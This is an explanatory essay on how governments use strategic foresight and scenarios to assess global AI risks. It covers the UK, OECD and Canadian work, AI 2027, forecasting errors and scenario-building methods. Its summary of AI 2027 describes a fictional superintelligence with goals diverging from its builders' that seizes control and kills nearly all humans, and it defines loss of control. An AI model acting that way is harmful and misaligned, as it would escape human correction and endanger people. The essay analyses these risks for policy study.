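# Strategic foresight as a method for assessing global AI risks across governments

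## What strategic foresight is and who does it for governments

Strategic foresight is the structured study of several plausible futures to improve present decisions. Governments have applied it to defence, energy and public health, and over the past few years to artificial intelligence. On 26 March 2025, for example, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and AI company staff spent a day in Ottawa working through different versions of the year 2030. The Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, hosted the event with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes how participants considered what each version would mean for national security if it came about and what a government should do beforehand, setting aside which version was most likely.

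### The basic terms

Each of those versions of 2030 was a scenario, a coherent description of one plausible future, normally without a probability. In one of them, AI has barely improved since 2026, but economies change a good deal because companies and ministries are still learning to use the AI they already have.

A forecast states how probable a defined event is by a defined date, such as "There is a 5 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence within five years." Cass-Beggs and da Mota use this figure hypothetically, arguing that even if the chance were that small, the stakes would oblige governments to have plans ready. Some researchers treat foresight and forecasting as the same thing, but the study *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies* distinguishes them. The distinction is useful because a good scenario may describe something that probably will not happen.

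Scenarios are meant for deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. A minister who wants to know what AI will be able to do in 2030 faces this kind of uncertainty, whereas a motor insurer can rely on long records of frequent accidents. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) states that neither more data nor more calculation can resolve deep uncertainty. That seems too strong. The same office revised its 2023 AI scenarios partly because of new evidence, including measurements by the research group METR of how long a software task an AI system can complete alone about half the time. That length rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Such evidence narrows the range of futures worth considering, even if several remain.

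A global AI risk is a possible harm from AI that crosses borders and that no state can prevent alone. If someone uses an AI system to design a pathogen, the epidemic will reach even countries with strict AI laws. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list attacks by malicious groups, war between AI powers, tyranny by whoever controls the strongest system, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. They also list the relative decline of countries that adopt AI too slowly. This decline is a serious worry for a finance minister, but a state can do a great deal about it by itself, so it is not a global risk in the same sense.

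Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at most or all of them. All three terms are imprecise. Cass-Beggs and da Mota concede that "vastly exceeding" human ability is a vague standard. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes AGI as AI that could exceed human intelligence across a broad range of activities, a stricter standard than matching it. Experts who disagree about when AGI will arrive may therefore be using different definitions of it.

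### From nuclear strategy to government offices

Scenarios came into policy through the study of nuclear war. Herman Kahn worked on the subject at RAND, a research organisation that began as a US military planning project and became an independent non-profit in 1948. *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) describes the method as an attempt to set out "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". The situation might be the escalation of a local conflict or the end of a war. Strategists had no series of past nuclear wars to calculate from, so they had to reason forward step by step.

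Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey, also at RAND, asked seven specialists how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Four of the seven were economists, according to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. This was an early Delphi survey, in which experts answer questionnaires over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gives the method's purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus a group of experts can reach. Scenario writers want nearly the opposite, a set of futures that differ from one another, so the two methods still have conflicting aims when governments use them together.

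Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traces scenarios from American thermonuclear defence projects to corporate planning in the late 1960s. The best-known corporate user was the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. From 1965 Shell planned with a system that looked six years ahead and assumed the future would bring more of the same. Pierre Wack, an economist at its French subsidiary, knew Kahn's work and tried it on two uncertainties: how much natural gas would come to market, and whether France would open up its oil trade. Combining them gave four scenarios, which were of little use because, as Wack (1985) admits in *Scenarios*, they merely restated doubts the managers already had.

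Shell's later scenarios started from the interests of the main actors. The planners expected Iran's reserves, for instance, to begin shrinking within about five years, and concluded that Iran would then switch from expanding production to raising prices. In its introduction to Wack's article, the *Harvard Business Review* credited this work with preparing Shell's management for the possibility of the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its date.

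Wack was describing his own department. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a less flattering history based on the scenario archives in Oxford, treats the story that Shell foresaw the oil shock as the start of a myth, which historians paid by Shell later helped to spread. On this reading, the scenarios also served the company's interests. Oil-producing states and environmentalists were both arguing that oil was a limited resource, and Shell responded with scenarios in which innovation overcame the limits. It also gave its first scenarios to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil producers' organisation. The scenarios' effect on Shell's decisions remains uncertain, because we can't know what the company would have done without them. But the archives do give readers of any scenario good reason to ask who wrote it and what the writer hoped it would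 lead to.

Governments adopted the method and set up permanent offices for it. Singapore's defence ministry was using scenarios in the 1980s and opened an office for them in 1991, which moved to the Prime Minister's Office in 1995. The government added its present unit, the Centre for Strategic Futures, in 2010. Shell (2013) included a chapter on Singapore in its book marking forty years of Shell scenarios. Finland's parliament created a Committee for the Future in 1993, after a deep recession, and made it permanent in 2001. In 2010, Canada turned a policy research group with roots in the Privy Council Office into a foresight centre, Policy Horizons Canada. In the United Kingdom, the Government Office for Science's foresight team serves all departments.

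The dates for Singapore, Finland and Canada come from the School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021). The report also records that Health Canada closed its foresight unit after three years and that New Zealand disbanded its Commission for the Future after five. It is a good source for such facts, but its high marks for the "impact" of some national systems deserve more caution, because the school is paid to advise governments on foresight, the British government commissioned the study, and the evidence came from a literature review and interviews.

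### Who does the work, and who pays

**Units inside government** receive public funding, and senior officials guide their work. In Canada, a committee of deputy ministers, the civil servants who head departments, oversees Policy Horizons, and the Privy Council Office has a seat on the committee. The British team wrote its 2026 scenarios with the technology ministry and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, drawing on experts from universities and industry. More than 70 experts contributed to the 2023 scenarios.

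The great advantage of such a unit is that its readers can act on its work. According to the Government Office for Science, departments across the British government have tested policies against the 2023 scenarios. But the unit has to be discreet. It developed those scenarios in 2023 and published them only in April 2025, a long delay in this field. The 2026 document carries the words "This is not a statement of policy", gives no likelihoods, and assumes that the UK government takes no action at all. That assumption is sound, because a scenario that already included a policy could not be used to test it. It also spares officials from predicting in public how well their own ministers will do. The document still warns that without government intervention AI could cause serious and potentially even existential harm.

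Finland has spread the work more widely. Ministries write their own reviews of the future, and the government submits a Report on the Future to the parliamentary committee. Sitra, a fund that parliament set up in 1967, has its own finances and reports to parliament rather than to the cabinet. According to Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, the Government Foresight Group tries to connect all this work to decisions. Some of the people the School of International Futures interviewed complained of overlapping roles, but the overlap also has a benefit, because no single minister could shut the whole system down.

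**International bodies** depend on their member governments for money and their mandate. The OECD has 38 member countries, and its Expert Group on AI Futures meets for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. The co-chairs are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein, who leads foresight work at a German government policy lab. Like the Ottawa workshop, the group follows the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The OECD then publishes summaries without names.

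An international body can offer common ground. Delegates from many countries can regard an OECD paper as partly their own in a way they can't with a British set of scenarios, however good. The OECD says, for instance, that experts differ on when or whether AGI will come but broadly agree that governments should plan for it. In its description of the group, the OECD cites no survey for that agreement, and the group advises only informally. A more serious limit is that China, one of the two leading AI powers, does not belong to the OECD and so is left out of any common ground found there.

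**Independent think tanks** raise money from foundations, companies, private donors and sometimes governments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported two recent projects on AI and security: the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) and a survey of security professionals by Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*. The federation states that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the funder's. There is no reason to doubt this, but a funder can influence the choice of subject without influencing the conclusions. Tkeshelashvili's survey, for example, asks how probable loss of control is, a question this funder cares about a great deal. The number of such reports that officials see in a year is therefore not independent evidence of how urgent the subject is.

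Think tanks can be blunter than governments. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) belongs to an annual series that aims at "provocative insights", which few ministries would want from their own staff. The Stimson Center's *Top 10 Global Risks*, written by people with experience in US intelligence forecasting, describes worries about "a rogue America", a phrase that no serving analyst could publish. CIGI's account of the Ottawa workshop recommends that nobody develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. The Privy Council Office co-hosted the workshop but has not adopted that position, and the account states that it does not necessarily reflect the views of all participants or their organisations. The arrangement suits both sides because officials can explore ideas in private and the think tank can publish what they could not. People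 also move between official bodies and think tanks. Cass-Beggs, for example, was head of strategic foresight at the OECD before he joined CIGI.

### The end of the US long-range unit

The United States shows how vulnerable a foresight unit inside government can be. From 1997, the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, published *Global Trends*, a public report on roughly the next 20 years. A team called the Strategic Futures Group wrote a new edition every four years, in time for each presidential term, and foresight units in other countries also used the report.

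On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation that would shrink her office (ODNI) by more than 40 per cent, according to a press release (ODNI, 2025). ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the changes says that the office is eliminating the Strategic Futures Group. It accuses the group of pushing a partisan agenda, and says that the draft of the 2025 *Global Trends* broke professional standards and "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". The 2025 edition was dropped along with the team. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports that Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the report had ever followed a political agenda, and that former officials said its treatment of climate change had become inconvenient.

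ODNI quotes nothing from the draft, so readers of the fact sheet cannot judge the charge of poor analysis. The other charge is that the draft disagreed with the president's priorities, which is not an analytic error. A team that looks 20 years ahead will eventually report something the government in office does not want to hear.

American foresight continues without the group. The Coast Guard, for example, had run a scenario programme for 23 years when *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies* examined it. But the intelligence agencies no longer provide a shared, public, long-range view. Their remaining public report, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), has a section on AI but deals with threats "primarily during the next year". The Center for Climate and Security (2026), whose own subject suffered most from the cuts, calls the result a blind spot and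 lists AI among the developments that the US government may now fail to foresee. Reviving *Global Trends* would be slow, because each edition took months of work under the outgoing administration before the incoming one received it.

### What a government wants to know

A government that turns to any of these organisations wants to know what could happen, what it should do, and with whom. Scenarios and expert surveys help mostly with the first question. Answering the second requires comparing policies across futures that nobody can rank with confidence. The third matters a great deal for a country like Canada, which is home to none of the companies with the most capable models, because the most important decisions may be taken in Washington, Beijing or a company boardroom. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise such countries to start building agreements without waiting for the AI powers, which could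 join later.

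## How scenarios differ from forecasts

The organisers of the Ottawa workshop chose futures they considered "plausible", a word readers easily take to mean "probable". The Government Office for Science distinguishes possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures. A future is possible if nothing we know about the world rules it out. It is plausible if someone can also describe a chain of causes leading to it from the present, and the description is coherent and consistent with the available evidence. For example, it is possible that every government will switch off its country's AI data centres by 2030, but this is hardly plausible until someone explains why rival states would all do it. A probable future has a high chance of happening, usually better than even. A preferred future is one that somebody wants, however unlikely it is.

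A minister who is told that a scenario is plausible learns only that it cannot be dismissed, not how probable it is. A scenario with a 2 per cent chance and another with a 40 per cent chance may both be plausible.

A scenario that was plausible when it was written can later become implausible. In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) used evidence up to October 2025 and found four broad futures plausible: AI progress could stall at about the October 2025 level, slow down, continue, or accelerate until AI matches or surpasses people at most tasks. AI systems have since moved well beyond that level, so a stall there is no longer plausible, although a stall at a higher level still is.

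### Why official scenarios carry no probabilities

The Government Office for Science says the likelihood of its scenarios is "outside the scope" of its work. Hobbs and colleagues at the OECD and the appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* also assign no probabilities. The British and OECD teams both cite uncertainty, since a published probability would imply knowledge that nobody has.

Forecasts assign probabilities to outcomes, but this is hard to do with the British and OECD scenarios. The probabilities of several outcomes add up to 100 per cent only if exactly one of them must happen. The British scenarios can overlap, and the world could pass from one into another. The OECD scenarios leave gaps, as the OECD paper states. For instance, AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau, which fits none of the four neatly. The British scenarios also assume that the UK government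 does nothing, although it intends to act, so it is hard to say what a 30 per cent chance of one of them would mean.

There is a good case for leaving probabilities off scenarios, but a minister with a limited budget still has to judge how likely they are. Suppose a retraining scheme costs £10 million now and would save £50 million if AI displaced many office workers by 2030, but nothing otherwise. The scheme is worth its cost only if the chance of that displacement is above 20 per cent. A minister who approves it on those grounds has judged the chance to be higher than that, even if nobody wrote down a figure. Some methods compare policies without using probabilities, but someone still has to decide which futures are likely enough to include.

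In practice, scenario authors still judge likelihood, but in words rather than numbers. The Government Office for Science writes that AI systems will "likely" act with more autonomy by 2030 and expects a few large companies to keep dominating frontier AI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a stall in AI progress unlikely, and human control of a superintelligence "highly unlikely" if one arrives soon. When Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what they expected by 2030, the answers matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. Readers can't tell whether "unlikely" means 3 per cent or 30. The reports would be more useful if they kept their scenarios as they are and added rough ranges for a few well-defined outcomes, such as how long a task AI will be able to complete alone in 2030.

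### How detail changes judgement

Adding detail to a story makes it less probable, because each new detail could turn out to be wrong. If a story has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). With ten such steps, the chance falls to about 11 per cent.

That figure is the probability of the whole story, not of its ending. An AI system might escape human control by many routes. If three different ten-step stories end that way, and no two of them can both come true, their probabilities add up to about 32 per cent. So it is also a mistake to multiply the probabilities of the steps in one story and conclude that its ending is improbable.

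Adding detail to a scenario can't make it more probable, but people tend to think it does. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a test of 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The average estimates were 0.47 per cent with the invasion and 0.14 per cent without it, even though an invasion followed by a suspension is only one of the ways a suspension could happen. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

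In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) found a related effect they called unpacking, in which separate estimates for the parts of a category add up to more than the estimate for the whole. They asked 120 Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a particular cause. The average estimate for natural causes was 58 per cent, but separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 per cent, although they cover the same deaths. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32 per cent and the separate estimates added up to 53 per cent.

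A set of scenarios can mislead because each story supplies causes, and because the set unpacks a vague thought, that something unusual might happen, into several vivid possibilities. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) found that this affects even experts. He had specialists work through scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and, in a similar exercise, the future of Japan. They assigned higher probabilities to more of the futures, until their totals were well above 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among the people Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of his research, but here their openness hurt them because they could find something convincing in every story.

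Governments do not use scenarios mainly to improve their forecasts. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied transport professionals who judged infrastructure investments before and after working through scenarios. Their opinion of an investment rose if it looked useful in the scenario and fell if it didn't, so an official who reads only one scenario will probably favour whatever suits that future. The exercise had no general effect on the professionals' confidence, but those who used several scenarios leaned towards more flexible investments, which is roughly what a foresight unit hopes for.

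The experiments suggest an easy precaution. Participants can write down their probabilities before they read any scenario, then give new ones afterwards that add up to 100 per cent, including one for "none of these".

### AI 2027, a forecast in the form of a story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is much more detailed than any government's scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its coding in early 2027 and then its research. China steals the company's model. Within about a year OpenBrain has a superintelligence that shows signs of having different goals from its builders'. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and by 2030 AI systems control almost everything and kill nearly all humans with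 a biological weapon. In the other they slow down for a few months, which is just long enough to make the system safe.

The authors' stated goal was "predictive accuracy", so the work is a forecast as well as a scenario. Eli Lifland, one of them, explained the resulting compromise in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research. For the main points, such as the speed of progress and the involvement of governments, the authors chose what they thought most likely. They then filled in details they knew were individually improbable. For example, they had to give the AI systems a particular goal, and Lifland recalls putting the chance of the one they chose at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

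He also pointed out that a story made up only of the most likely events would be too calm. Suppose an extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any given month. The best guess for each month is that it won't happen. But over two years there is a 52 per cent chance that it happens at least once, so a writer who follows the best guess every month will describe an unusually uneventful future.

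Lifland said that one reason for writing a scenario was that it "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. This helped the scenario reach a large audience, and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, the authors' organisation. But judging by the experiments on detail, the qualities that held readers' attention also made the story seem more probable than its authors believed it to be.

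Much of the confusion about *AI 2027* concerned the date. The AI Futures Project considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but thought AGI would more likely than not come later. If 2027 has a 15 per cent chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50 per cent, may be several years later. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with new estimates in the early 2030s, as if the project had withdrawn a firm prediction. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that several newspapers had compared an old most-likely year with a new median. The objection is fair, but the year in the scenario's title made this misreading easy to foresee.

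The authors have published their median forecasts for AGI over several years, which few forecasters do. They define AGI strictly, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 figures below apply the shift of about a year and a half reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
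|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Forecasts changed again in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They mean a system so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace its AI systems with the best human team in the world. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3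 to 3 times, and the forecasters, who published in a hurry, warned of possible errors in their modelling. The change therefore relies heavily on one uncertain estimate for one company. Still, a government that relaxed in January because the scenario's dates had moved later would have had to reverse itself within the year.

The AI 2027 scenario is specific enough to be graded against events, which would be impossible for a scenario that mentioned only "rapid progress" and "rising tensions". *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated in February that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By August the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70 to 90 per cent. It judged that the passage on automated coding in early 2026 closely matched events. The passage on China looked more like a miss, since Beijing did not seem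 to have merged its AI projects into one national effort. Both assessments come from people who wrote the scenario, but they publish their misses.

### The argument from a 5 per cent chance

Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set aside how likely their scenarios are and consider "What if they occurred?" But their case for acting relies on a probability. They argue that if there were a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years, governments would be obliged to have plans. They offer two premises, that there is credible evidence AI could develop this fast and that the consequences would be enormous. The conclusion also requires that planning does some good and doesn't cost too much.

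Some invented figures illustrate the argument. Suppose AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The disaster would cost £1 trillion, and good planning would reduce the damage by 1 per cent. The expected benefit of planning is then 0.05 × 0.2 × £1 trillion × 0.01, or £100 million. That would justify a £10 million planning unit but not a £1 billion programme with the same effect. The 20 per cent chance of harm matters as much as the 5 per cent chance that AGI arrives.

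A sceptic can object that, by this reasoning, anyone with a frightening enough story should get money. If the disaster is a thousand times worse, the chance of AGI can fall from 5 per cent to 0.005 per cent without changing the result. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an unarmed robber who promises his victim an astronomical reward in exchange for the victim's wallet. Someone could also tell an equally grave story about the opposite risk, in which a country is too cautious about AI and a hostile power comes to dominate it.

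The reply is that 5 per cent is not a tiny chance. Over five years it is about 1 per cent a year, and governments routinely prepare for less likely events. The UK's public register of national risks includes some with a chance below 1 per cent. The argument also requires credible evidence, which most frightening stories lack. Large companies are openly trying to build AGI, and researchers can measure how fast AI systems are improving, whereas the mugger offers no evidence.

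I think this succeeds as a case for making plans.

The argument gives much less support to expensive measures. The case for the halt to AGI development that Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend, for instance, depends on how likely AGI is to do harm and whether a ban would hold. A government that actually set likelihood aside also could not distinguish this argument from the mugger's.

### What forecasters expect

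The 5 per cent was hypothetical, but real forecasts exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047.

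The words "assuming that happens" make one estimate conditional on the other, so the overall chance is their product. A 25 per cent chance by 2039 times 80 per cent gives 20 per cent, or nearly 8 per cent in the first five years if the risk is spread evenly over 13 years. This calculation is crude, because the risk may not be evenly spread and the medians may come from different people. But the Ottawa figure is at least within the range that fairly cautious experts' estimates imply.

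These forecasts may well be too cautious. The institute also asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

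However, the errors do not all run in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses cases in which forecasters overshot. Forecasters also tend to change their views together. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, nearly all the forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. When so many people revise together, they are probably reacting to the same few pieces of news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

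### Attaching questions to scenarios

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes combining scenarios with forecasts. A foresight team first writes its scenarios. For each one, it then looks for questions that will have a clear answer fairly soon and whose answers would differ between scenarios. Forecasters estimate the answers and keep updating their estimates, which gives officials an early indication of which scenario is becoming more likely.

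Suppose a government team gives a 20 per cent chance to a future in which AI progress takes off, and 80 per cent to one with slower progress. It asks whether AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by a certain date. The team thinks a "yes" has a 90 per cent chance if progress is taking off and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. A "yes" would then raise the probability of a take-off from 20 to 43 per cent, and a "no" would cut it to about 3 per cent. If a "yes" were equally likely in both futures, the answer would not change the probability of either.

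Good questions are hard to find. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, so benchmark results can help decide between early and late timelines. But some people expect AGI late because they think benchmarks measure progress towards it poorly, and a high score won't change their minds. Access is also a problem. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that a verdict based on public evidence could come late if companies do not quickly release their most powerful systems. A government that wants timely answers may therefore need a right to information from the companies.

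Forecasters can also assume a scenario and estimate its consequences. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters did this for several hypothetical scenarios of faster AI progress. The sample is far too small to settle anything about AI, but the pilot shows that forecasters can quantify a scenario's effects without estimating how likely the scenario is.

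### AI as a forecaster and as a foresight tool

Keeping dozens of such forecasts up to date used to require a standing panel of skilled people. AI may now do much of this work. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025, language models forecast better than the average member of the public but not yet as well as superforecasters. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had an error score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. In the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, one AI system came 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and another 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. But most entrants answer only some of the questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them in spring, the AI system also came 33rd, a little below the middle. It ran on a Claude model from 2025, so the result probably understates what newer systems can do.

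Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that combining superforecasters with AI works best. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it could still be right. A more serious reservation is that contest questions usually have answers within months, whereas neither people nor machines have a record of correct forecasts about the arrival of AGI. AI forecasters built on the same underlying model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them can be little more informative than a single forecast.

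Foresight teams have mostly used AI for basic tasks. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) presents a survey of 167 practitioners in 55 countries, carried out with the OECD in mid-2025. The respondents came from the two organisations' networks and the Dubai Future Foundation, and may be keener on new methods than the profession as a whole. Two-thirds already used AI, mostly to search and summarise material, according to the World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future*. While 39 per cent named saved time as the main benefit, only 10 per cent named the development of scenarios.

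Many respondents found AI's output shallow, and they worried that its largely English-language and Western sources would hide early signs of change elsewhere, which would be a real handicap in assessing global risks. The survey also predates today's systems, which write much better stories. This is also a danger, because a team can now add convincing detail to any scenario in minutes, and that detail is no evidence that the scenario will happen.

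## How a set of AI scenarios is built

A foresight team has to decide which futures to describe before adding detail to any of them. This choice matters at least as much as the writing, because governments seldom prepare for a future that nobody has presented to them.

Teams usually produce a scenario set, a small group of contrasting scenarios that draw on the same uncertainties. The procedure is easiest to follow in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) by the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which covers the British set of 2023. The team worked quickly so that its scenarios could inform the AI Safety Summit the UK hosted in November 2023, and it warned that it might have missed some evidence.

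### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

The team began by looking for critical uncertainties, which are factors that would greatly affect the outcome but whose course is unknown. When the team was fairly sure how an important factor would develop, it treated that development as background to every scenario. For example, it assumed that AI models would keep improving for a few years and that a few companies would stay at or near the frontier. Desk research and expert workshops produced a list of 27 narrower uncertainties, such as whether researchers would be able to interpret what happens inside a model and whether countries would bring their supply chains home. The team grouped these under five headings: capability, access to AI systems, safety, use, and geopolitics.

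The team then wrote two outcomes for 2030 under each heading, both extreme but plausible. For capability, the low outcome was AI that improved gradually and only responded to requests under human oversight. The high outcome was an early form of AGI that set its own goals and improved itself. The team conceded that two outcomes per heading were unrealistically few, but with five headings they still produced 32 possible combinations.

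Thirty-two scenarios are too many to use, so the team compared each outcome with every other and discarded the combinations that seemed incoherent or particularly implausible, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and interesting, rather than the most likely.

In "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than investors had hoped. In "AI 'Wild West'", many moderately capable systems are in circulation, some of them made for crime. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", technology firms automate many jobs and the public turns against them. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", very capable systems spread through the economy, and one may be too general for anyone to evaluate fully. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", powerful open-source models cause harm through misuse and accidents. The team restored gradations only at this last stage, by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 under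 every heading.

### A grid small enough to check

Morphological analysis is the technique for cutting 32 combinations to 13. A team lists every combination of outcomes for several uncertainties and removes those that contradict themselves. Testing pairs of outcomes instead of whole scenarios can save a great deal of work, because if two outcomes can't occur together, the team can remove every combination that contains both.

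A small example needs only three uncertainties: how capable AI is, how widely people and firms adopt it, and how many workers lose their jobs to it. With a low and a high value for each, there are eight combinations. Two rules, simplified from the Government Office for Science's notes on how its uncertainties affect one another, do the striking out:

- Rule A: large job losses require wide adoption.
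- Rule B: large job losses require highly capable AI.

| Capability | Adoption | Job losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Keep |
| Low | Low | High | Strike out (A and B) |
| Low | High | Low | Keep |
| Low | High | High | Strike out (B) |
| High | Low | Low | Keep |
| High | Low | High | Strike out (A) |
| High | High | Low | Keep |
| High | High | High | Keep |

Five combinations remain. Rule A is close to common sense, since AI that hardly anyone uses can't replace many workers. Rule B is more of a judgement, and the office doesn't follow it strictly. In one of its 2026 scenarios, AI at the lowest level of capability still causes significant layoffs in the most exposed industries. Without rule B, the combination of low capability, high adoption and high job losses would also remain.

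Ruling out a single pair of values removes eight of the 32 combinations in the British grid, a quarter of the total. Four forbidden pairs can be enough to leave 13, for instance if the five uncertainties are arranged in a row and no two neighbours may both take their high value. GO-Science's chapter on method gives the totals but not the pairs that failed, so an outsider can't tell how many of the 19 discarded futures were contradictions and how many merely looked unlikely in 2023. The difference matters because unlikely things have happened quickly in AI.

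The small grid also helps to find gaps. In one surviving row, AI is highly capable, but few people use it and few jobs are lost. The 2023 set contained a similar scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. No scenario in the 2026 set fits that row, although the office acknowledges that legal, cultural or organisational barriers could produce such a future.

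### The 2026 revision

The Government Office for Science published its new set of AI scenarios in June 2026. It made job losses a sixth uncertainty because the old heading of "use" had mixed up how widely people use AI with how this affects employment. Six uncertainties with five possible scores each would give 15,625 combinations. The team adapted four of the five new scenarios from old ones rather than starting from scratch.

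| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score means more of what is being scored, which isn't always good. A 5 for job losses, for example, means AI replaces large numbers of workers. The scores are also rough. Slow Burn scores 2 for access in an annex but 3 in the scenario itself.

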